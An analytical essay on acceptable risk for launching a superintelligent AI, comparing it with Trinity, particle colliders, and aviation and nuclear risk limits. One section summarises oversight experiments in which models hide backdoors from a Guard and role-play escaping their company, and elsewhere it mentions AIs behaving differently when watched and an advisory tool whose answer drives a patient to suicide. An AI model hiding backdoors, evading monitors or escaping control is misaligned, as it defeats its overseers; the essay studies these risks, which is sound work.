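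The builders might therefore score the tool on how well its users understand its advice, but then the tool would be choosing its words for their effect on people. In an example that Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and costs nothing.

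Karnofsky responded with a procedure based on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The program would compute AIXI's best plan and print it. People would then question the program about the plan's effects and adjust the goal until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that the formula defines AIXI's goals in terms of the signals it receives. A user could specify a pattern of signals as the goal, but nobody knew how to specify a state of the outside world, so Yudkowsky argued that the procedure would fail before it produced a useful plan to inspect.

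Later events have supported Tallinn's forecast about what owners would do. Developers built language models that answered questions, then connected them to other software so they could write and run programs and complete long tasks, because this made them more useful. The separation Karnofsky described was possible, but few developers chose to keep it.

### How much concern a project has to show

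In October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to question the institute's strategy. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, published the transcript. In it, Yudkowsky expressed little hope of approaching a project that was about to build AGI and handing it a safety method. He said its builders would need to have worked from the start with a concern "way, way beyond" anything he saw in existing AI projects.

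He wanted strictness mainly in whatever sets the system's policies and changes its code. A component that only searches for proofs can be as messy as its builders like, provided that it cannot interfere with the rest of the system, because another component can check each proof. Steinhardt saw more of a sliding scale, on which a project could add safety later if researchers had done more technical work beforehand.

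Yudkowsky already refused to proceed without positive knowledge of safety, and here he indicated how sure he thought builders could become. He could not imagine a team that had soundly calculated a 90 percent chance of its superintelligence working but had no way to raise that to 99.99999 percent, a one-in-ten-million risk of failure. But he did not think statistical testing could establish even a 90 percent chance.

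His reason was that the tests and the launch would take place under different conditions. If someone draws 1,000 good items from a well-mixed barrel, the chance that the next is bad is below about one in a thousand. But a superintelligence would have options that no weaker version had. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that works to make people smile makes them happy in 10,000 trials because it has no other way to produce smiles. Once it can make smiling faces directly, it no longer needs to make people happy.

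Steinhardt and Amodei objected that an AI with such a crude idea of happiness would fail at ordinary tasks long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would fully understand the difference between this crude idea and real happiness, and that its programmers would be mistaken about which one it wanted. The objection holds for an AI that misunderstands the world, but not for a capable AI whose builders have misread its goal. Yudkowsky added that failed predictions expose false beliefs and lead an AI to correct them, but nothing similar corrects a wrong goal, because an AI can succeed at everything it tries while wanting the wrong thing.

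He also wrote that the builders should press "Run" when more time under supervision would do more harm than good. In 2001 he had similarly compared launching today with launching tomorrow, but he now expected the builders to have a mature theory that could estimate how much each kind of human checking reduces the risk.

Muehlhauser noted that some people he talked to would accept weaker guarantees for AI than engineers already require of autopilot software.

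### What a proof was meant to deliver

Yudkowsky wanted the reliability of a proof only in the part of the AI that approves changes to its own code, although "Provably Friendly" sounds like a promise that nothing will go wrong. With that reliability, each change would not add a new chance of ruining the AI's goals.

A long chain of changes shows why this matters. If each of N changes fails independently with probability e, the chance that none fails is

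(1 − e)^N

Setting this equal to 0.99 gives an e of about 0.01 ÷ N, or one in 100 million for a million changes. To be 95 percent sure from tests that e is that low, a team would need to run about 300 million independent trials under the same conditions as the real changes, without a failure.

Each step can carry much more risk when the chain is short. If 20 generations of AI each help to build the next, a total risk of 1 percent allows a risk of about one in 2,000 per generation. The risk per step can also shrink as the AI improves. If the first change has a 1 percent chance of failing and each new version halves that chance, the total risk stays just under 2 percent, however long the chain. But a more capable AI will protect its goals more carefully only if it aims to keep them, and it will protect wrong goals just as well.

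That points to what the formula leaves out. It treats failures as separate accidents, but a single mistake in the specification, the formal statement of what the AI should want, makes every step fail together. Each new version may preserve the goal perfectly, and the goal is wrong. If s is the chance of such a mistake, and the mistake is fatal, the chance of success is

(1 − s) × (1 − e)^N

The values below are invented, except for the 90 percent, which is Karnofsky's figure, treated here as entirely specification error. Each row is for an assumed million changes.

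| Chance that the specification is wrong (s) | Chance that each change fails (e) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in a million | 65% |
| 5% | 1 in 100 million | 5.9% |
| 5% | 0, because of a perfect proof | 5% |
| 90% | 0, because of a perfect proof | 90% |

The proof removes most of the risk if the specification is probably right, but none if the specification is wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that safety depended mostly on "proving the right thing". He wrote that doom was guaranteed without any proofs, and that the AI might work with proofs of stable self-modification. He added that most goals that look good at first glance would kill everyone even if the AI kept them perfectly. He was confident that a team at 90 percent could easily reach 99.99999 percent, but that would also require a way to check the specification, which more work on the proof would not provide.

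Goertzel had raised further doubts about proof. A theorem about a computer applies to a physical machine only under assumptions about physics. Scientists sometimes revise such assumptions, and a false one is a case of model error. "Safety" and "Friendliness" are vague, shifting ideas that people grasp largely through experience, so a precise definition may miss what matters. He also suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic computers would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

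These objections count against treating a proof as sufficient for launch. They count less against requiring one, because others can challenge the builders' assumptions once they are written down. The requirement is hardest to defend if no practical system could ever meet it, since it would then have to be judged as a permanent ban.

Researchers have since revived the idea under the name "guaranteed safe AI". They look for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification within the model. This suits narrow tasks in settings that engineers can describe well. By 2026 nobody had produced such a proof for a leading general-purpose AI, and companies were releasing these systems based on tests.

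## The first atomic bomb test and the particle colliders

Karnofsky imagines a launch in which experts have checked the safety argument but nobody can undo a mistake. Physics has precedents for this. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, and again before two large particle colliders started up, scientists asked whether the experiment might destroy the world. Each time they concluded it would not, and went ahead. The world survived, but that alone does not show that their reasoning was good enough for the stakes.

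### Could the bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the group feared the explosion would heat the nearby air enough to start this fusion, and that the reaction would spread. The group also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapor.

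Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's reaction: "It would be the ultimate catastrophe." He thought accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men still felt they had to press ahead, because German scientists might be building a bomb for Hitler. They would try to quantify the risk as they went.

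Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure needed to ignite the atmosphere. The weak point was that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Another physicist, Emil Konopinski, worked on the problem and concluded that ignition could not happen. The subject had become a joke by the eve of the test, code-named Trinity. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Enrico Fermi taking bets on whether a successful explosion would destroy the world.

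The test took place on July 16, 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument the following year in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which electrons in that air lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it.

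Where the three lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would fuse about as often as their physical size allowed, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electron volts, the energy of the most worrying reaction. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the energy gains at every temperature.

The ratio of energy losses to gains, called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter. But heating enough air to the most dangerous temperatures would have taken on the order of a thousand tonnes of completely burned bomb material, and the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a much larger fireball, light scattering off the electrons would carry away still more energy.

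The report ends less confidently than this suggests. Teller and his co-authors allowed for a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The people who approved Trinity were right that the air would not burn, but the measurement that best supported them came after the test. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and they found that Teller and his co-authors had assumed too high a rate.

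By then the original reason for accepting the risk had also gone, because Germany had surrendered two months before the test. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) adds that German scientists apparently never considered using fast neutrons, without which a uranium bomb would only fizzle. Compton and Oppenheimer had weighed their project against the prospect of a German bomb, but Germany was much further from building one than they feared. In July 1945 the pressure came from diplomacy instead. If the test had been delayed, the president would have started negotiating with the Soviet Union and Britain at Potsdam without knowing whether the United States had a working bomb.

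### Compton's three in a million

The best-known risk figure from Trinity appeared in print 14 years later, in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced this number. Konopinski and his co-authors had calculated a safety factor, which is a ratio of energies. Kent noted that they gave no probability and no results from which anyone could derive one. He asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was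 far too large.

Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent inferred that he had probably given the figure. If so, it is useful evidence of what Compton thought acceptable in wartime, but we can learn almost nothing about the bomb from it. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing them all amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. That might seem tolerable in a war that killed tens of millions, if one counts only people then alive.

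### Castle Bravo

Some scientists distrusted this kind of reassurance even when the calculation looked sound. In 1946, before the first underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned that a bomb might start a fusion reaction in the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he argued that even the best minds cannot imagine everything that might happen when people go far beyond what has been tried before.

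Los Alamos made a mistake of this kind eight years later. On March 1, 1954, it tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the underlying physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. That reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

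The earlier calculation was more cautious. Konopinski and his co-authors chose the most dangerous plausible value for each quantity, whereas the Bravo designers tried to predict the yield as accurately as they could. Pessimistic values protect against errors about the reactions a calculation includes, but much less against a reaction it omits, which is what went wrong at Bravo.

### The colliders and the cosmic-ray argument

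A particle collider accelerates beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and crashes them together, which concentrates a lot of energy in a tiny space. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the alarm to a published comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who called it a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the machine would make strangelets. He added that a disaster was not plausible, but the press took up the story.

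A strangelet would be a small clump of strange matter, which contains a third type of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter and the clump had a negative charge, the clump would attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had theoretical reasons to doubt nearly every step of this scenario.

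They considered two other disasters. Empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, in which case a violent enough collision could start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A collision might also create a tiny black hole. Theory predicts that it would evaporate at once, but nobody has observed this. Black holes became the main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine that CERN, the European physics laboratory, started in 2008.

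The main empirical argument that colliders are safe came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space. They have been striking the Moon, the planets and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions destroyed planets or stars, astronomers would see the results.

The comparison is not exact, because whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits a nearly stationary nucleus flies onward at high speed and may not have time to react with anything. Two beams that meet head-on can leave their product almost motionless, where it could do more harm, so the reviewers needed further assumptions. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the dangers. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999) drew on the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years. A group at CERN considered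 cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any resulting strangelets would slow down, end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them, so the number of stellar explosions that astronomers observe limits how often this can happen.

These arguments give upper limits on the risk, and the true risk may be zero. The limits in the table cover ten years of operation, and the last column shows each limit multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive.

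| Evidence and assumptions | Upper limit on the risk | Upper limit on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main case | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, if the Earth is destroyed slowly | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| The Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

### Kent's case for a stricter limit

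Kent accepted that the theoretical arguments might be enough to show that RHIC was safe. He objected that both groups had also presented their cosmic-ray limits as sufficient without asking how small a limit had to be. In the first version of their paper, the Brookhaven reviewers wrote that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

The CERN group wrote that its main limit showed RHIC was safe to run for 500 million years. But that limit allows for a risk of 1 in 50 million per decade, which over 500 million years gives a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. The limit therefore cannot establish that such a run would be safe.

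The Moon's survival is only weak evidence against a risk as large as the Brookhaven limits. If the risk were exactly at one of those limits, cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon during its lifetime, and the chance of their making none would be about 37 percent. To rule out a risk with 95 percent confidence, the average would have to be about three, so each limit would have to be about three times as high.

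After Kent wrote to them, the Brookhaven reviewers removed the reassuring phrases and stated that they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable. Kent (2000) noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that they now also conceded that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties could invalidate all the empirical limits, though they still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. By then the US government had authorized the experiments, based partly on the original version of the review, and Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

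He derived his own limit from expected deaths. If p is the chance of killing everyone, the expected toll is

p × 6 billion

The expected number of deaths from a collider is the probability that it kills everyone multiplied by the world's population. With 6 billion people, that probability must be below one in 6 billion for the expected number to be less than one. Kent defended this measure by imagining that RHIC was certain to kill exactly 120 people. No government would have approved it. People generally consider a gamble with many lives at least as bad as the certain loss of the average number, so a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone, which also averages 120 deaths, should be at least as unacceptable. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

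Kent then compared the collider with existing policy on radiation. British rules for storing nuclear waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people. That is five expected deaths per million years. Extinction would kill 6 billion people, so a yearly extinction risk of about one in 10^15 would have the same expected toll.

Counting future generations makes the limit stricter still. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity could last another billion years, then extinction would mean the loss of 10^17 lives, about ten million times the present population. The yearly limit drops to one in 10^22. On this count, Compton's three in a million would mean an expected loss of 300 billion lives.

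Some people told Kent that limits like these would make progress impossible. He thought it was too early to say, since Brookhaven had hardly tried to lower its limits, and a delay for more theory and cautious preliminary experiments would almost certainly have lowered them. Others proposed an "asteroid test", which allows an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, around one in a billion per year. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger does not normally justify imposing an avoidable one. For example, a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more die of natural causes.

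He partly accepted the objection that he had ignored the benefits. Physics research might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and a small chance of this could outweigh an even smaller chance of disaster. But that would be a reason to take the risk, whereas the public had been told that the risk was negligible. Supporters of a Friendly AI project can likewise argue that a considerable risk is worth accepting for a cure for most diseases, but they cannot then describe the risk as too small to matter.

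### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A limit of one in 10^15 is hard to meet because of model error. A calculated risk holds only if the calculation is sound, so Ord and colleagues add the cases in which it is not:

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that disaster would be unlikely even then, with a chance of one in a thousand. The total is

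(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the disaster happened, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report was wrong and not that the world had been extraordinarily unlucky.

Beyond a certain point, therefore, making the calculated risk smaller has almost no effect on the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis of black holes at the LHC, once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. If the other two numbers in the example stay the same, replacing one in a billion with 10^−40 leaves the total at one in a million.

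A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who know that an error could kill, get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 percent of cases. The CERN group's argument about strangelets had around 30 steps, and if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in the argument would be about 0.3 percent.

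Flaws can enter through the calculation, the model or the theory. The mix-up of metric and imperial units that destroyed a Mars probe in 1999 was a calculation error. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, because the designers knew the relevant physics but applied it too narrowly. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was inadequate. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. Repeating all the arithmetic checks only for calculation errors.

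The collider argument did contain a flaw in its model, which its expert reviewers had missed. In 2005, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, the remaining observers would see a surviving Earth. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the reviewers had assumed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using when the Earth formed compared with other planets, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. That result was reassuring, but RHIC had already been running for five years on the flawed argument.

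Builders can reduce the second term by finding another argument that does not depend on the first. The LHC analysis gave three arguments that any black holes the collider made would not destroy the Earth. Black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have been trapped in the Earth and other bodies, which still exist. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments have to fail for a disaster to happen. The extra arguments help less if they share an assumption, because one mistake could then defeat them all.

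The table applies the formula to several cases. The first three use the collider example's figure for the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. The last two assume that an AI has an even chance of causing a catastrophe if its safety argument is flawed.

| Case | Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
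| One argument, much smaller calculated risk | 10^−40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Two independent arguments | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion |
| AI with one safety argument | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| AI with a far more reliable argument | 1 in a billion | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 million |

If an argument that strangelets pose no danger is flawed, the world is probably still safe, because strangelets probably do not exist. The same flaw rate is far more dangerous in arguments about a superintelligence if Yudkowsky is right about how few AI designs are safe, because a machine built on a flawed argument would probably be dangerous. The last row shows what his figure of 99.99999 percent would require. If a flaw would be fatal half the time, people must be able to trust arguments of that kind to fail less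 than once in 5 million, and nobody has a track record that could justify that trust.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues instead calculated how low that risk would have to be. With 6.5 billion people alive and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the total risk must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They knew of no argument for a figure that low and thought the report should not settle the question, though they did not claim that the LHC was dangerous.

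One might object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that a pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method. If there is a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong and the reported one in a billion is right, the remaining 10 percent chance that their method is right still raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

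### Tegmark's Compton constant

Tegmark has since asked AI companies to do a calculation like the one attributed to Compton. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), on which he is the senior author, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. It gives Compton's figure as three in 100,000, ten times the one in Kent's account. Tegmark wants companies to calculate the constant by a shared method, so that the results would create political pressure to act. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told the press, as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

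The paper studies scalable oversight, in which a weaker AI that people trust supervises a stronger one that they do not. The researchers treat this as a contest between a Guard and a stronger opponent called Houdini, and rate the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

A Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time. An AI's rating in an oversight game is different from its general ability, which the researchers measured with scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. In their model, an AI needs some minimum general ability to play a game at all. Above that, its skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability until more ability no longer helps.

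Language models played four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model, called Houdini, hides a malicious function in a program, and another, called the Guard, looks for it. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI tries to escape from its company while another model narrates and decides whether it got out.

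In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis gained little. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from ability than Guards did, but mainly because more capable Houdinis wrote more working backdoors, which were no harder to spot than those of less capable Houdinis.

The researchers then calculated how well a chain of supervisors would work. A trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Shorter steps make each contest easier for the supervisor, but every step must succeed. In one example, the final AI is 400 points more capable than the first Guard, and Guards have a 400-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis. A single 400-point step succeeds 50 percent of the time. With two 200-point steps, each succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With three steps, the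 chance that all succeed falls to 56 percent, so two steps work best in this example.

With the best number of steps and a 400-point gap, the estimated success rates were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. The Debate rate is close to chance, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The rates fall as the gap widens.

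PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's own calculations gave a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The main text of the paper contains no such estimate for a real superintelligence. The closest results are the failure rates of 90 and 90.6 percent in Backdoor Code and Wargames. If the 90 percent comes from these, it depends on assuming that the games resemble real oversight, the gap is about 400 points, the straight lines continue beyond the models tested, and success at one step does not depend on success at another. Engels and colleagues warn that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

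The results of the games also assume that the stronger AI tries to win, because the researchers instructed it to. An estimate of the probability of losing control must also account for the chance that the AI would try. If it would try in 20 percent of cases and oversight would fail in 90 percent of those, the risk would be 18 percent.

Model error can also lower an estimate that starts high. Suppose the 90 percent estimate has an even chance of resting on a flawed model, and that the risk would be 10 percent if so. The total risk is then 50 percent, still far higher than any figure in the collider debate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related point that estimates of AI risk must come from expert judgment, which is imprecise and contested, but that the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. Engels and colleagues cite opinions ranging from AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that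 the risk is negligible, to Amodei's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, to the view that losing control is the default outcome.

They add that the risk accumulates if people have to take it repeatedly. If each new generation of AI brings a separate 10 percent chance of permanently losing control, and a new one arrives every year, the chance that humans are still in control falls to half in about six and a half years. At 1 percent per generation, this takes 69 years. Society can therefore lower the risk by launching new generations less often as well as by making each launch safer.

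The collider reviewers could check their theories against cosmic rays, which had already produced enormous numbers of similar collisions at higher energies. No known natural process has produced self-improving AIs, so their builders have no comparable evidence. Tests on weaker systems are a poor substitute, because an AI may behave differently when people are watching. Trinity had no close natural equivalent either, but its physicists understood the forces between nuclei and could show that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. AI researchers have no theory of that quality for predicting what goals a system will have after training.

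## Airliners and nuclear reactors: how engineers set acceptable risk

The physicists who checked the first atomic bomb and the particle colliders had no agreed risk limit to compare their results with. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set such limits, and some AI experts would like to use them for AI. Whether the limits suit a Friendly AI project depends on where the numbers came from and what else regulators require.

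### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure in an airliner's systems should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this figure to the British officials who certified Concorde in the 1960s.

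The officials began with the accident record, which showed roughly one severe accident per million flight-hours. They estimated that hazards in the design of onboard systems caused about 10 percent of these accidents, so they wanted such hazards to cause fewer than one in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure was impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning distinct ways in which its systems could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

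(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

So the limit comes from the safety of air travel in the 1960s and a round guess that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Nobody worked out how much risk passengers ought to accept. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause a severe accident every million hours on average.

Even a limit of one in a billion per flight hour leaves some risk across a whole fleet. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 90 million hours in all. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9 percent chance of occurring in that fleet. If all 100 failure conditions were at the limit, the airlines should expect about nine catastrophes. The FAA does not treat its figures as accident targets. It has kept them because aircraft designed under the full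 set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

Less serious failures may happen more often.

| Type of failure | Worst typical effect on people | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
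| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | About 1 in a billion |

The scale stops there, so a failure that would kill 300 people has the same limit as one that would kill two. For a machine that runs continuously, one in a billion per hour is about 1 in 114,000 per year. One proposal would set a cap of 1 percent per month for AI companies, which is nearly 14,000 times as high over the same period.

The FAA requires manufacturers to do more than calculate a low probability of failure. They must assume that any single part may fail during any flight, however unlikely they think that is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA makes exceptions only in rare cases, such as when the failure is physically implausible. It also rejects a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

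### What British regulators call tolerable

In 1986, a report on a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it much as it is.

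HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended this approach to all industries. It divides risks into three bands by a person's yearly chance of death. The figures below are for members of the public.

| Yearly risk of death | Band | What regulators expect |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | The operator reduces the risk or stops, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
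| Between the two limits | Tolerable | The operator reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | The operator keeps its precautions in place, and regulators seldom ask for more |

HSE based the limit for workers, 1 in 1,000, on the most dangerous work that large groups ordinarily accept. It set the public limit ten times lower, which happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million is roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which few people change their behavior to avoid. For new nuclear stations, HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000, which it thought they could broadly achieve. Like the Concorde officials, HSE started from risks that people already lived with.

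In the middle band, an operator may traditionally refuse a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. According to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the nuclear industry takes this to mean that, near the unacceptable level, an operator can refuse a measure only if it costs more than about ten times its benefit. Near the level at which regulators stop pressing for more, it can refuse once the cost exceeds the benefit. For a safety benefit worth £1 million, the operator would have to spend up to about £10 million in the first case and £1 million in the second. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, does not consider whether the operator can afford the measure, so a small company has to meet the same standard as a large one.

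The British approach combines an absolute standard with a relative one. In 2001 Yudkowsky set no upper limit on the risk and would have allowed a launch if waiting offered little improvement. The British approach sets a limit, and an operator that meets it must still look for improvements. A Friendly AI team that could cut its risk substantially by working for another year would have to wait, unless the delay did far more harm than the extra risk.

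Critics think regulators and operators apply the approach too strictly. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* gives the example of radiation around nuclear sites. Regulators combined the one-in-a-million risk with the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. That produced a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people outside a site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from other sources, mostly natural background radiation and medical procedures. Operators spend heavily to meet such targets, with little gain in safety. The review recommends that the government, rather than regulators, decide what is tolerable, because the decision involves weighing the benefits of nuclear activity against its risks.

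The government replied in March 2026 in *Building our nuclear nation*. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and asked an expert panel to examine how the nuclear sector applies the tolerability framework. People still disagree about where the limits should be, even in an industry with decades of operating experience.

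### Why more deaths mean a lower limit

A limit on each person's risk works badly for a danger that would kill everyone at once. If an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each year, each person's yearly risk from it is also 1 in 10,000, which is just within the public limit. With eight billion people alive, that is 800,000 expected deaths a year, and the chance of extinction within a century is about 1 percent. Even a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million, at the edge of the broadly acceptable band, amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

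Regulators therefore also consider how many people one accident could kill. Besides killing more people, a large accident does other damage. A nuclear disaster, for instance, could leave land and buildings unusable for a long time. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites that could have major chemical accidents, states that decisions about whether a safety measure costs too much should reflect the prospect of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". HSE also thinks society may refuse some risks, however unlikely, because the consequences would be too extreme.

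HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This criterion comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. HSE had studied the danger to people living nearby, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

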